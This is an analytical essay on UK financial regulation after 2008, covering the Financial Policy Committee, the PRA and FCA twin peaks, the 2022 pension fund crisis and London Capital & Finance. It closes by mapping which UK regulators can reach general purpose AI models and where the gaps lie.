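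The largest restriction is that directions can only concern measures the Treasury has prescribed by order, normally after a vote in both Houses of Parliament (sections 9L and 9N). In an emergency, the Treasury can make the order first, but it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it.

Parliament created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) before deciding what tools it would have, the reverse of what McFall had advised. The government argued that the tools were largely untested and that ministers would need to adjust them, which is easier by order than by a new Act. It asked an interim committee to study possible tools, including higher capital requirements during booms, extra capital against particular kinds of loan, and limits on leverage. The government's choice seems reasonable, since waiting to settle the tools might have left the UK without a macroprudential authority for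 years, but it made the FPC's powers depend on later decisions by ministers.

The Act also requires the Bank to publish a record of each FPC meeting within six weeks, covering decisions to act and decisions not to (section 9U). The FPC must publicly explain any decision not to act. Twice a year, it must report on the state of the financial system and assess its own success, and the Governor and the Chancellor must then meet to discuss the report.

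### The PRA and the FCA

Section 6 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* replaces the opening of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Legally, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the old Financial Services Authority (FSA) with a new name and fewer functions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) began as a subsidiary of the Bank of England, with the Governor as its chairman.

The PRA's general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it authorises, mainly by preventing them from harming the stability of the financial system (section 2B). It supervises banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. For insurers, it has a second objective, to help protect policyholders. The PRA is not required to prevent every firm from failing (section 2G).

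The FCA's overall aim is to make sure that financial markets work well. Its three objectives under this aim are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition (sections 1B to 1E). It regulates the conduct of firms that the PRA supervises. It also oversees thousands of other firms, such as financial advisers, usually for both conduct and soundness. The UK therefore applied twin peaks mainly to the firms whose failure could do the most damage.

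The two regulators have a duty to coordinate. Each must consult the other before doing anything that could seriously hinder the other's objectives, and must seek the other's information and advice where appropriate (section 3D). They must explain how they will do this in a memorandum of understanding, review it every year and publish it, and the Treasury must lay it before Parliament (section 3E). The duty applies only where coordination is compatible with each regulator's own objectives and the burden is not out of proportion to the benefits. The memorandum need only describe their roles "in general terms".

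If it is unclear which regulator is responsible for a matter at a firm the PRA regulates, the Treasury can assign it to one of them by order, with Parliament's approval (section 3G). This is quicker than passing a new Act.

Section 3I deals with the kind of conflict in the insurance example. The PRA could forbid the FCA to order immediate repayment if it thought the order might threaten financial stability or make the bank fail in a way that would harm the system. The PRA must consult the FCA first and give written reasons, which it must normally publish. The FCA has no matching power over the PRA, so stability takes priority over customers' claims in the most serious cases. In lesser disputes the two still have to reach agreement.

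### Public money in a crisis

The 2006 memorandum had left the Bank and the FSA to decide when to alert the Treasury. Under section 58 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Bank must notify the Treasury immediately if it sees a material risk of circumstances in which public money may be needed, for instance to support a bank. According to the Act's official notes, the authorities must set out what they consider a "material risk" in a separate crisis memorandum.

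The section 58 duty would probably have changed little at Northern Rock, since Alistair Darling heard about the bank early. It would help more if the Bank were tempted to handle a slower problem by itself. The duty depends on the Bank recognising the danger. In 2016 Parliament added a *Duty of Bank to provide information to Treasury*, which lets the Treasury ask its own questions about what a bank's failure could cost the public.

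After a notification, the Treasury can also use its *power of direction* under section 61 if it considers this necessary to deal with a serious threat to stability. It can then order the Bank to lend to a particular institution or to use its powers over failing banks. In 2007 Darling could refuse an emergency loan but probably could not have insisted on one. A version of the crisis memorandum that the Bank published in 2017 makes the Chancellor and the Treasury solely responsible for deciding whether and how to use public funds.

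Section 64 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* requires the Treasury, the Bank and the PRA to coordinate their work on stability. The requirement does not cover the FCA, although a scandal over a bank's treatment of its customers could also lead to a run on the bank.

### How a decision would reach a mortgage lender

Suppose the Financial Policy Committee notices that a growing share of new mortgages exceeds 90% of the value of the home. A family that borrows £190,000 to buy a £200,000 house will owe £20,000 more than the house is worth if prices fall by 15%. Alan Morrison, an Oxford professor, told the Treasury Committee in 2009 that limits on such loans were likely to be among the most effective macroprudential tools. Adair Turner was more cautious and wanted regulators to "think very deeply" first.

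If the Treasury has already prescribed a tool for this purpose, the FPC can direct the PRA and the FCA to limit riskier mortgages to a tenth of each lender's new mortgages. The PRA then writes a rule for banks and building societies, and the FCA writes one for lenders that take no deposits. Without both rules, borrowers could move to lenders not subject to the limit. A building society that had planned £750 million of smaller mortgages and £250 million of riskier ones could then make only about £83 million of the riskier ones unless it expanded its other lending. Its PRA supervisor checks the figures. The PRA and the FCA report to the FPC, which must review the direction within a year.

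Without a prescribed tool, the FPC can only recommend the limit. The PRA or the FCA could refuse, but its reasons would normally appear in the published record. The FPC could also ask the Treasury to prescribe the tool. If risky lending had moved to companies the law did not cover, such as firms that sold homes in instalments, the FPC could ask the Treasury to extend the list of regulated activities (section 9P). The Treasury can refuse and, unlike the two regulators, has no duty under that section to explain why.

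The table lists the main provisions alongside the gaps described earlier. Provisions numbered 9 are in the Bank of England Act 1998, those numbered 3 are in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and the last two are in the 2012 Act itself.

| Provision | Gap it was meant to close | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FPC's responsibility for systemic risk (9C) | Ownership gap | Members may share a mistaken view that risks are low |
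| Binding directions (9H and 9I) | Powers gap | Covers only tools that the Treasury has prescribed |
| Advice on which activities to regulate (9P) | Perimeter gap | The Treasury can decline |
| Duty to consult and seek information (3D and 3E) | Information gap | Gives way to each regulator's own objectives |
| Treasury orders on who is responsible (3G) | Ownership gap | Somebody has to notice the gap first |
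| PRA's power to stop FCA action (3I) | Command gap | Covers only threats to the system |
| Bank's duty to warn the Treasury (58) | Information gap | The Bank has to recognise the risk |
| Treasury's power of direction (61) | Command gap | Available only in limited circumstances |

### Objections before 2013

The UK government accepted that its plan would make the Bank of England much more powerful. The Governor would chair the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the board of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the committee that sets interest rates. Ministers said the FPC would answer to the Bank's board of directors, the Treasury and Parliament. They also kept the head of the PRA off the interest-rate committee, so that the person supervising banks could not directly influence monetary policy.

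The House of Commons Treasury Committee returned to the Bank's governance in *Financial Services Bill* (2012), which drew on ministers' undertakings about published records and reviews of past decisions. Section 3 of the Act created an Oversight Committee of the Bank's non-executive directors, which can commission reviews of the Bank's performance that the Bank must normally publish. This is a fairly weak check. A Bank employee can carry out a review if the Governor consents, and the one or two Oversight Committee members who may attend FPC meetings can speak only if the chair invites them.

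Bringing so much together also increased the risk of groupthink, as former deputy governor John Gieve had warned. The government's answer was to give the FPC outside members whose job would include challenging the consensus. Outsiders can help, but the Chancellor has to choose people with relevant knowledge or experience, and most people with that background had also underestimated the risks in 2006. The published record does not have to identify who said what, so a member who disagrees and turns out to be right may get little public credit.

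Opponents of dividing the FSA could also warn of turf wars. In 2009 newspapers had reported rifts between the tripartite authorities, although King and Myners denied them. Labour's Treasury had argued that a single regulator suited large firms offering many services, and had cited poor coordination under the system before 1997. Under the new plan every large bank would have two supervisors. The coalition responded by giving the FCA a seat on the FPC, imposing a legal duty to coordinate, and giving the PRA power to stop dangerous action.

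These provisions deal better with conflicts between regulators than with problems that each regulator leaves to the other. The duty to consult applies only when one regulator proposes to act. The 2010 plan expected the FPC to watch for risks at the edges of regulation, but only those that could threaten the financial system. No provision made anyone responsible for finding smaller problems that both the PRA and the FCA had overlooked.

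## How well twin peaks has worked

No large British bank has failed since the twin peaks system began in April 2013. This is only weak evidence for the new structure, because crises on the scale of 2008 are rare and other reforms would probably have made banks safer even if the FSA had stayed in place. International rules now require banks to hold much more capital, and enough liquid assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The Banking Act 2009 gave the Bank of England powers to deal with failing banks, and deposit insurance became more generous.

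The failure of Silicon Valley Bank's UK subsidiary in March 2023 shows how hard it is to separate the effects. Customers rushed to withdraw money on Friday 10 March, and by Monday morning the Bank of England had sold the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, with its deposits intact. In 2007 nobody had been able to arrange a weekend sale of Northern Rock. But the power to force the sale came from the 2009 Act, the subsidiary was small and HSBC wanted to buy it. The old tripartite authorities had done something similar with Bradford & Bingley, using a temporary version of the same power.

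Twin peaks is better judged by decisions that probably nobody would have taken before 2013. In June 2014 the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) recommended that mortgages of 4.5 or more times the borrower's income should be no more than 15% of new lending, and the PRA and the FCA put the limit into practice. The FPC also set a countercyclical capital requirement, which rises in good times and falls in bad ones. It had reached 1% of risk-weighted assets by late 2018, and the FPC cut it to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. The Bank's analysis now led to requirements on banks, as it had not before 2008, although nobody knows how much harm these measures prevented.

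### What the official evaluations found

The National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (2014) covers the new regulators' first year. The NAO examined costs, interviewed supervisors and surveyed people who dealt with the regulators. It found that the FCA cost £446 million to run in 2013–14 and the PRA £218 million, a total of £664 million, compared with £537 million for the FSA a year earlier. In December 2013 the FCA had the equivalent of 2,783 full-time staff and the PRA 1,032. The FSA had employed about 2,600 people before the crisis, though it expanded afterwards.

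Only part of the £127 million increase came from splitting the regulator. About £37 million paid for running two organisations instead of one, mainly support services and premises. Another £34 million paid for a new approach to supervision, especially more front-line staff. About £36 million, mostly for computer systems at the PRA, was due to both. The split therefore added between 7% and 14% to the FSA's budget, plus one-off transition costs of £117 million. The FSA's costs had already been growing by 9% a year, so the total would probably have risen without reform. Costs have risen since, as the regulators have taken on new duties. By 2024–25 the FCA was raising roughly £750 million a year from firms, and the PRA more than £300 million.

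Supervisors told the auditors that the split had given prudential and conduct supervision a clearer focus and encouraged earlier intervention. Staff at the two regulators got on well, but some feared these relationships would fade because they dated from their time together at the FSA. The PRA was unsure which data it could share. In one case, the PRA wanted to approve a firm's choice of board member while FCA staff wanted to refuse. A senior FCA committee decided there was too little evidence for a refusal, and the appointment went ahead. The PRA had not yet used its power to block FCA action.

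The auditors thought it too early to judge value for money, and they had no right to audit the FPC or the rest of the Bank. A 2016 Act gave them wider access to the Bank but did not let them review the merits of its policies. The Act also turned the PRA from a subsidiary into part of the Bank itself in 2017, with its own policy committee.

The FCA is especially hard to assess because conduct failures are slow to appear. According to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), firms paid £22.2 billion in compensation in less than five years from April 2011. Much of this was for loan insurance that banks had sold before the FCA existed, so the figure is more a reflection of the FSA's record than the FCA's.

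In a 2015 inquiry into how the government prepares for the future, the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee criticised the Treasury's planning for crises (UK Parliament, *Treasury has not learned a key lesson of 2007 crash*, 2015). The Treasury accepted that another shock as large as that of 2007–08 was possible, yet the government left financial risks out of its National Risk Register and so did not consider them alongside dangers such as pandemics. The committee noted that the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had different responsibilities and wanted all three to take part in "war games".

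The committee's chair, Bernard Jenkin, said it had found no evidence that the government and the City were practising for the worst case. This was perhaps too harsh, since in October 2014 British and American ministers and central bankers had rehearsed the failure of a large international bank. But the committee also wanted exercises in which a financial crisis starts outside finance, as happened in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

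The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, set up in 2014, has mostly reviewed particular activities, such as the stress tests of large banks. Its staff work for the Bank and report to the Bank's directors. This gives them good access to information, but they are not well placed to judge whether the Bank has too much power.

The most favourable verdicts come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose staff assess the UK's financial system every few years. In 2016 they concluded that the new framework for macroprudential policy appeared appropriate. In a paper on the subject, *United Kingdom* (2022), they wrote that it "has proven its effectiveness". In their wider assessment that year, they partly credited the post-crisis reforms and active macroprudential policy for how well the financial system had coped with the pandemic. But government support for wages and business loans had also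 protected banks from losses, so the pandemic did not test regulation alone. The IMF team also finished its work in November 2021, ten months before a crisis in pension funds exposed a weakness in the framework.

### The pension fund crisis of 2022

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members an income based on their salary and years of service. In 2022 there were 5,131 of these schemes, and 9.6 million people relied on them, according to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023). To value its promises, a scheme calculates how much it would have to invest today to pay them. To pay £100 in ten years' time, it needs about £68 now if it can earn 4% a year, or £82 if it can earn only 2%. A scheme's liabilities therefore rise when interest rates fall, even though it owes its pensioners the same amounts.

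Liability-driven investment (LDI) means holding assets that rise and fall in value with a pension scheme's liabilities. The closest match is long-term gilts, which are UK government bonds. But many schemes had less money than they needed to pay the pensions they had promised, and they also wanted to own shares, which they expected to earn more. Borrowing let them hold gilts against their liabilities and own shares as well.

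Suppose a pension scheme puts £50 million into an LDI fund, which borrows another £50 million from banks and buys £100 million of gilts. The fund has leverage of two, because its assets are twice its capital. Suppose gilt prices then fall by 30%, as in an example that Cunliffe (2022), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave to MPs. The gilts are now worth £70 million and the debt is still £50 million, so £20 million of capital remains and leverage has risen to 3.5. To return to two, the fund must get £15 million from the scheme or sell £30 million of gilts.

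Many funds had borrowed more. One peer said in a Lords debate that leverage of four or seven was common (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Markets*, 2022). In September 2022 the yield on 30-year gilts, the annual return to someone who buys at the current price, rose by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. A rise of that size cuts the price of a typical 30-year bond by about a fifth. A fund with leverage of four would have lost 80% of its capital, and one with leverage of five would have lost all of it.

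The schemes lacked cash at short notice, but they were not necessarily worse off, because higher interest rates also reduced the value of their liabilities. The peer compared their position to that of Northern Rock, which had also borrowed short-term to pay for long-term commitments. Large schemes usually had their own LDI portfolios, but small ones shared "pooled" funds with many others, and their trustees could not provide money as fast as gilt prices were falling. The pooled funds then had to sell gilts, which lowered prices further and forced more sales.

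The crisis followed the government's "mini-Budget" of Friday 23 September. By Monday evening LDI managers were warning the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday evening several said their funds would probably run out of capital and have to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to the funds would then have taken the gilts and probably sold them too.

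Bank staff worked through the night with Treasury officials. On Wednesday morning the FPC recommended action, the Treasury agreed to cover any losses, and the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts until 14 October. Thirty-year yields fell by more than a percentage point that day.

*Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) explains how the Bank designed the purchases. The Bank considered lending through banks, which is usually safer for public money, but the funds needed to reduce their debts and a loan would have increased them. It instead offered to buy up to £65 billion of gilts, at prices low enough that funds would sell to it only as a last resort. It bought £19.3 billion of gilts and had sold them all by 12 January 2023.

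At Northern Rock, a month passed between the first warning and the emergency loan. In 2022 the authorities took about two days to respond, and there is no sign that any of them waited for another to take charge. By then the Bank had a clear legal duty to protect financial stability, and the Treasury was ready to support it. The serious failures came earlier, while leverage was building up.

The oversight of LDI was spread across several bodies.

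| Part of the arrangement | Who oversaw it |
|---|---|
| Pension schemes and their trustees | The Pensions Regulator |
| LDI funds, mostly based in Ireland and Luxembourg | Regulators in those countries |
| UK firms managing the funds' investments | FCA |
| Consultants advising trustees on investments | Largely outside the FCA's remit |
| UK banks lending to the funds | PRA for soundness, FCA for conduct |
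| The financial system as a whole | Bank of England, through the FPC |

The FPC had noticed part of the danger in 2018. It checked whether the pension schemes that used the most derivatives could meet demands for cash if interest rates suddenly rose by one percentage point, and said the authorities needed to monitor leverage in LDI funds. The Pensions Regulator surveyed schemes in 2019, and the Bank took some reassurance from the answers. But this work concentrated on large schemes, and the worst trouble in 2022 was in the pooled funds that small schemes used. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told MPs that looking at 85% of the market had left the other 15% "relatively obscure".

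Nobody collected data regularly after the survey, so leverage grew without the regulators seeing it. Sarah Breeden of the Bank described a "complete absence of data on leverage in the sector". Cunliffe confirmed that the Bank had not run stress tests on LDI funds, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*. This information gap was unusual because no authority had the missing facts, so permission to share data would not have closed it.

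There was also a gap in responsibility. The pensions consultant John Ralfe told the Work and Pensions Committee that "everybody thinks somebody else is lying awake at night worrying about it". Stephen Pugh, an adviser to trustees, had once asked the Pensions Regulator about a possible instability in the market for protection against inflation. The regulator recognised the problem but replied that its guidance assumed the Bank would keep the system stable. The Bank, meanwhile, was relying on the Pensions Regulator to monitor the schemes.

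The FPC's powers were also weak here, because it can give directions only to the PRA and the FCA. The 2012 Act had connected the three bodies at the centre of the old dispute much more closely, but it left out the Pensions Regulator, which was responsible for £1.4 trillion of assets and had no duty to consider financial stability. The Work and Pensions Committee, which took evidence from all the main regulators, called the framework "not fit for purpose" for managing systemic risks.

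Better data might not have been enough. The largest daily rise in 30-year yields since 2000 had been 0.29 percentage points, and regulators and fund managers treated a rise of one percentage point as a severe test. Regulators could have surveyed every pooled fund using the same test and still missed some of the danger. But they would have learned which funds had borrowed the most and how many small schemes would need to find cash at the same time.

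In March 2023 the FPC recommended that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise of at least 2.5 percentage points in gilt yields, on top of what they needed for everyday movements. It also wanted the Pensions Regulator to have a remit to consider financial stability, according to Professional Pensions' *Bank of England tells TPR to set minimum 250bp level of resilience*. Ministers said they would consider changing the remit. By September 2025 the Pensions Regulator had found larger buffers and quicker ways to provide cash, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2025). Schemes had also reduced their use of LDI.

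### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, which are high-risk loans from members of the public to a company. When it collapsed in January 2019, 11,625 people held bonds worth £237 million, and the administrators thought bondholders might recover as little as 20% of their money.

A British firm needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out activities on a list set by law. LCF was authorised, but most or all of its revenue came from issuing its own bonds, which was not on the list. It could therefore truthfully advertise itself as authorised while selling a product that the FCA did not regulate. Many customers took the authorisation as a sign of quality. Elizabeth Gloster, the former judge who led the official investigation, called this the "halo effect".

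The London Capital & Finance (LCF) case was partly a perimeter gap, but the FCA regulated the firm's advertisements and could decide whether it was fit to be authorised. In a 2020 report, summarised in the FCA's *London Capital & Finance Investigation*, Gloster put most of the blame on how the FCA worked. Staff had little encouragement to look at what an authorised firm did outside the perimeter. The team that checked advertisements raised concerns with LCF six times, yet nobody referred the firm to the supervision or enforcement divisions. Staff who reviewed LCF's documents lacked the training to spot signs of fraud in its accounts.

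Members of the public had also tried to warn the FCA. Its call-handlers sometimes failed to pass on allegations of fraud, and some reassured callers about the bonds because LCF was authorised. A few wrongly told callers that the official compensation scheme covered the bonds. Bailey, who ran the FCA from 2016 to 2020, told MPs that the warnings were among 200,000 calls and that the FCA had inherited no system for finding them.

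The information and ownership gaps were both inside one regulator, the FCA. One team knew about the misleading advertisements and another received the allegations, but nobody was responsible for putting the two together. A duty for the FCA and the PRA to coordinate could not have helped, because the PRA had no part in supervising LCF.

Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report into the collapse of London Capital* says it is "at the least, possible" that with better regulation the FCA would have stopped LCF from raising so much, though Gloster did not claim that this would certainly have prevented the losses. The FCA also regulated the conduct of about 26,000 firms in 2014, roughly nine for each member of staff. The Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021) records Bailey's warning to MPs that the FCA "cannot do everything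 that is within its perimeter". This is a fair point about firms in general, but less so about LCF, which had drawn repeated warnings from the FCA's own staff.

The FCA accepted the nine recommendations that Gloster addressed to it, and banned the mass marketing of mini-bonds like LCF's. Closing the gap in the law took longer. The Treasury consulted on it in 2021, and new rules on public offers that cover mini-bonds took full effect in January 2026, seven years after LCF failed. Other perimeter gaps have closed almost as slowly. In early 2021, an official review recommended regulating "buy now, pay later" credit, but the law that brought it under the FCA set a start date of July 2026.

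An earlier Treasury Committee had suggested giving the FCA a formal power to recommend changes to its perimeter. The government refused, saying it already discussed the subject regularly with regulators. The FPC has such a power, but only for threats to the financial system, and a scandal that ruins a few thousand savers is too small to count as one.

### Australia's twin peaks

The LCF case might suggest that the FCA only needed more time to become a good conduct regulator. Australia's conduct regulator had already had longer. Since 1998, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has supervised the soundness of firms, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has supervised their conduct.

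Australia's large banks survived the 2008 financial crisis, but in December 2017, after years of scandals over their conduct, the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with the legal power to compel firms to produce documents. The commission, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, held public hearings on selected cases. It found that financial firms had charged customers for advice they never received, and that some had kept charging people they knew had died. The largest firms later paid or offered billions of Australian dollars in compensation.

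Underlap explains little of this, because ASIC had the responsibility and many of the powers it needed. In his 2018 interim report, Hayne said that ASIC had rarely taken firms to court over misconduct and that APRA never had. ASIC tended to start by asking how it could settle a matter by agreement, and Hayne wanted it to start by asking why it should not go to court. A separate conduct regulator can still be too accommodating to the firms it sees every day, even though it does not have to neglect customers in favour of banks' soundness.

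Hayne's final report of 2019 recommended keeping twin peaks, but it found a boundary problem in superannuation, Australia's system of workplace pensions, where both regulators oversaw the trustees who run the funds. Hayne proposed that APRA remain responsible for prudential standards and ASIC take the lead on how trustees treat their members. The report also recommended a legal duty for the two regulators to cooperate, and a new body to assess how well each performs. The government created that body in 2021. The commission investigated misconduct and did not compare regulatory structures, so its support for twin peaks is more an informed judgement than a finding.

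### Complaints of overlap, and the mergers of 2025

Financial firms mostly complain about overlap between the regulators rather than underlap. The National Audit Office found in 2014 that when both regulators had to approve a new firm, a decision took three weeks longer on average than it had under the FSA. Two regulators can both supervise a firm without slowing decisions, but if both must approve it before it can open, the firm has to wait for the slower one.

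In 2023 Parliament gave the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective to support the UK's international competitiveness and economic growth. The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee reported on their progress in June 2025. Its chair, Michael Forsyth, warned of a "disproportionately high cost of compliance", caused partly by regulators' overlapping remits, according to Insurance Journal's *Regulators Are Harming UK as a Financial Center, Lords Warn* (2025). The committee also found that the regulators did not understand the combined burden of their rules, as City AM's *City regulators' growth mandate 'pointless' without major reform* reports.

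Some of the overlap involved the Financial Ombudsman Service, a body outside twin peaks that settles disputes between customers and firms. The committee thought it had become a "quasi-regulator" (Jones, 2025, *Clarity and culture change required at UK regulators, House of Lords report*). If the ombudsman interprets a rule more strictly than the FCA does, a firm that followed the FCA's view may still have to pay compensation. The committee wanted the two bodies to interpret rules consistently.

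The inquiry was about growth and did not try to measure what the regulators had prevented. Evidence of this kind tends to favour lighter regulation because it includes what firms spend on reports and applications but not the failures that supervision averted, which nobody can count. The committee attributed the regulators' caution partly to the repercussions of the financial crisis, according to HFW's *House of Lords report on the regulators’ secondary international competitiveness and growth*. That caution may be excessive, but political pressure for lighter regulation helped to weaken supervision before 2008.

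The government had already begun to simplify the system. In March 2025 it announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, a small body that opened in 2015, and move most of its work into the FCA. The regulator's job was to promote competition and innovation in payment systems and protect their users. It was legally a subsidiary of the FCA but had its own objectives and powers. Some payment companies had to deal with the FCA and the Bank of England as well, and ministers said the merger would reduce that burden.

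Merging the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) into the FCA carries the usual risk that the smaller body's work will lose out to the larger one's other priorities. In October 2024 the PSR began requiring banks to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to scammers, up to £85,000 each. Similar projects may get fewer staff and less attention inside the FCA unless payments keep a separate team and budget.

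Two further changes followed in 2025. In July the Treasury announced plans to cut the legal deadline for deciding a new firm's complete application from six months to four. A shorter deadline directly addresses slow decisions and keeps both regulators' expertise, though it could tempt them to check less carefully. In October the government decided that the FCA should also replace more than twenty professional bodies in supervising lawyers and accountants for money laundering. This should make standards more consistent and make one body clearly responsible. It also adds tens of thousands of firms to the FCA's responsibilities, and an overly wide remit was part of the reason ministers decided to break up the FSA in 2010.

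## Which UK regulators can reach general purpose AI

Banks and financial advisers need a regulator's permission to operate, but a company can train or release an AI model without such permission, because UK law has no list of AI activities that require authorisation. Developers and deployers must obey general laws on data protection, equality, consumer rights and product safety, each with its own regulator. Most of these laws place duties on the organisation that uses a model, so regulators have much more control over a hospital or an employer using a model than over the company that built it.

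### The sectoral approach since 2023

The Conservative government set out this approach in a white paper in March 2023. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force. Central teams in government would monitor risks across sectors, help regulators coordinate and look for gaps between them. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers asked several regulators to publish their plans for AI and announced £10 million to build regulators' expertise.

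Labour's manifesto promised to go further, with binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In office, Labour agreed with a House of Commons committee that the UK needed AI-specific legislation. It said it would shortly consult on proposals and put what is now the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

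The AI bill was repeatedly delayed. The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, contained 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. According to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the government chose to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors. One of the 37 bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses test products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules.

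By the autumn ministers sounded more worried. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A new AI Taskforce now reports directly to the prime minister. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

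A week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith's (2026) critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more broadly. On that interpretation, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill if, for example, an energy company used its model. Even on this reading, the power would reach developers through the essential services that use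 their models, and ministers would still have to write the detailed rules.

### One model, from training to use

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can act when an American company trains a general purpose model on text from the public internet that includes information about people in Britain. It can demand information about the training, set conditions and order the company to stop using the data. In *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), a transcript of evidence given by three regulators to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, the ICO's William Malcolm said its remit runs from the training of models to the apps on people's phones. The ICO is also gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses.

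These powers are harder to use against companies based abroad. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI £7.5 million. Clearview, an American company, had copied billions of photographs to build a facial recognition database. It argued that UK law did not apply to it and won its first appeal. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO in October 2025, more than three years after the fine.

What the law covers is a bigger limit. If the company finds during training that its model could help someone make a biological weapon or evades its operators' control, this is not a data protection matter. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also investigate developers, but for unfair competition or misleading consumers. No UK regulator has the job of deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

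The ICO, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and Ofcom, the communications regulator, cannot refuse approval for a new AI product. The ICO and the EHRC confirmed this when Shami Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked them. Three weeks later, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Chakrabarti asked the minister, Narayan, which regulators could block a system. Narayan mentioned the legal conditions for automated decisions about people, and said that most other regulation checks compliance after release.

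The AI Security Institute partly fills this gap. It has more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models, often before release, but developers give it access voluntarily. According to Computer Weekly, a House of Commons committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that some developers had not provided their models for testing before release. In October 2026 Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the US government to retain the Institute's access. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have needed those negotiations. Narayan also said the Institute was now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

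The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt deployment. It points out that the Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the Institute and a developer assess a model differently. The Institute could warn ministers, but ministers would have to persuade the developer to act. If the developer had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone could have copied them and nobody could recall the model.

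Like the Bank of England before 2008, the Institute can warn but not compel. It is better placed in one way, because it examines individual models itself, while the Bank relied on the FSA's data. But the Bank could try to persuade the FSA to act, and the Institute has no equivalent regulator.

If a software company uses a general purpose AI model in a hospital tool that suggests diagnoses, the tool counts as a medical device because it has a medical purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can order it off the market if it is unsafe, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals in England. But the law normally treats the software company, not the developer of the underlying model, as the manufacturer. If the developer updates the model and the tool's advice gets worse, the MHRA can remove the tool but has no general power to make the developer correct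 the model. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into an ordinary chatbot may not be using a medical device.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used an invented case to illustrate the problem in recruitment. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it with a foreign developer's model. The model learned from biased employment records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim. Equality law would normally hold the accountancy firm responsible, although it knew least about the model. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate the employer and go to court, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can enforce the rules on automated decisions, but neither routinely inspects how employers recruit. The EHRC's budget stayed at £17.1 million from 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann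 Stephenson, described as a 35% cut over ten years.

When a developer offers its own model to the public as a consumer chatbot, regulators can reach the developer directly as the provider of a service. The CMA can act if the developer misleads its customers, and the ICO can act if it misuses their data. Ofcom can act on illegal or harmful content, but only if the chatbot is a type of service that the Online Safety Act covers.

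| Step | Who can demand information | Who can set requirements | Who can stop it | Where nobody can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | ICO on personal data; CMA on competition and consumer matters | ICO and CMA, on the same matters | ICO, by banning the use of personal data | Dangerous capabilities; safety of the training itself |
| Release | ICO and CMA, as above; AI Security Institute only if the developer agrees | ICO and CMA, as above | ICO or CMA, if the company breaks their rules | Tests before release; a delay on safety grounds |
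| Hospital | MHRA, CQC, ICO | MHRA on the device's maker; CQC on the hospital; ICO on patients' data | MHRA can remove an unsafe device; CQC can restrict the hospital's services | Faults in the underlying model, except through the companies that use it |
| Job application | EHRC, ICO | ICO on automated decisions; EHRC enforces equality law | ICO; EHRC through the courts | Discrimination that starts with the model's developer, in most cases |
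| Consumer chatbot | Ofcom if the Act covers the service; CMA, ICO | The same three | ICO and CMA by order; Ofcom through the courts | Harmful content from chatbots outside the Act, as the law stood in February 2026 |

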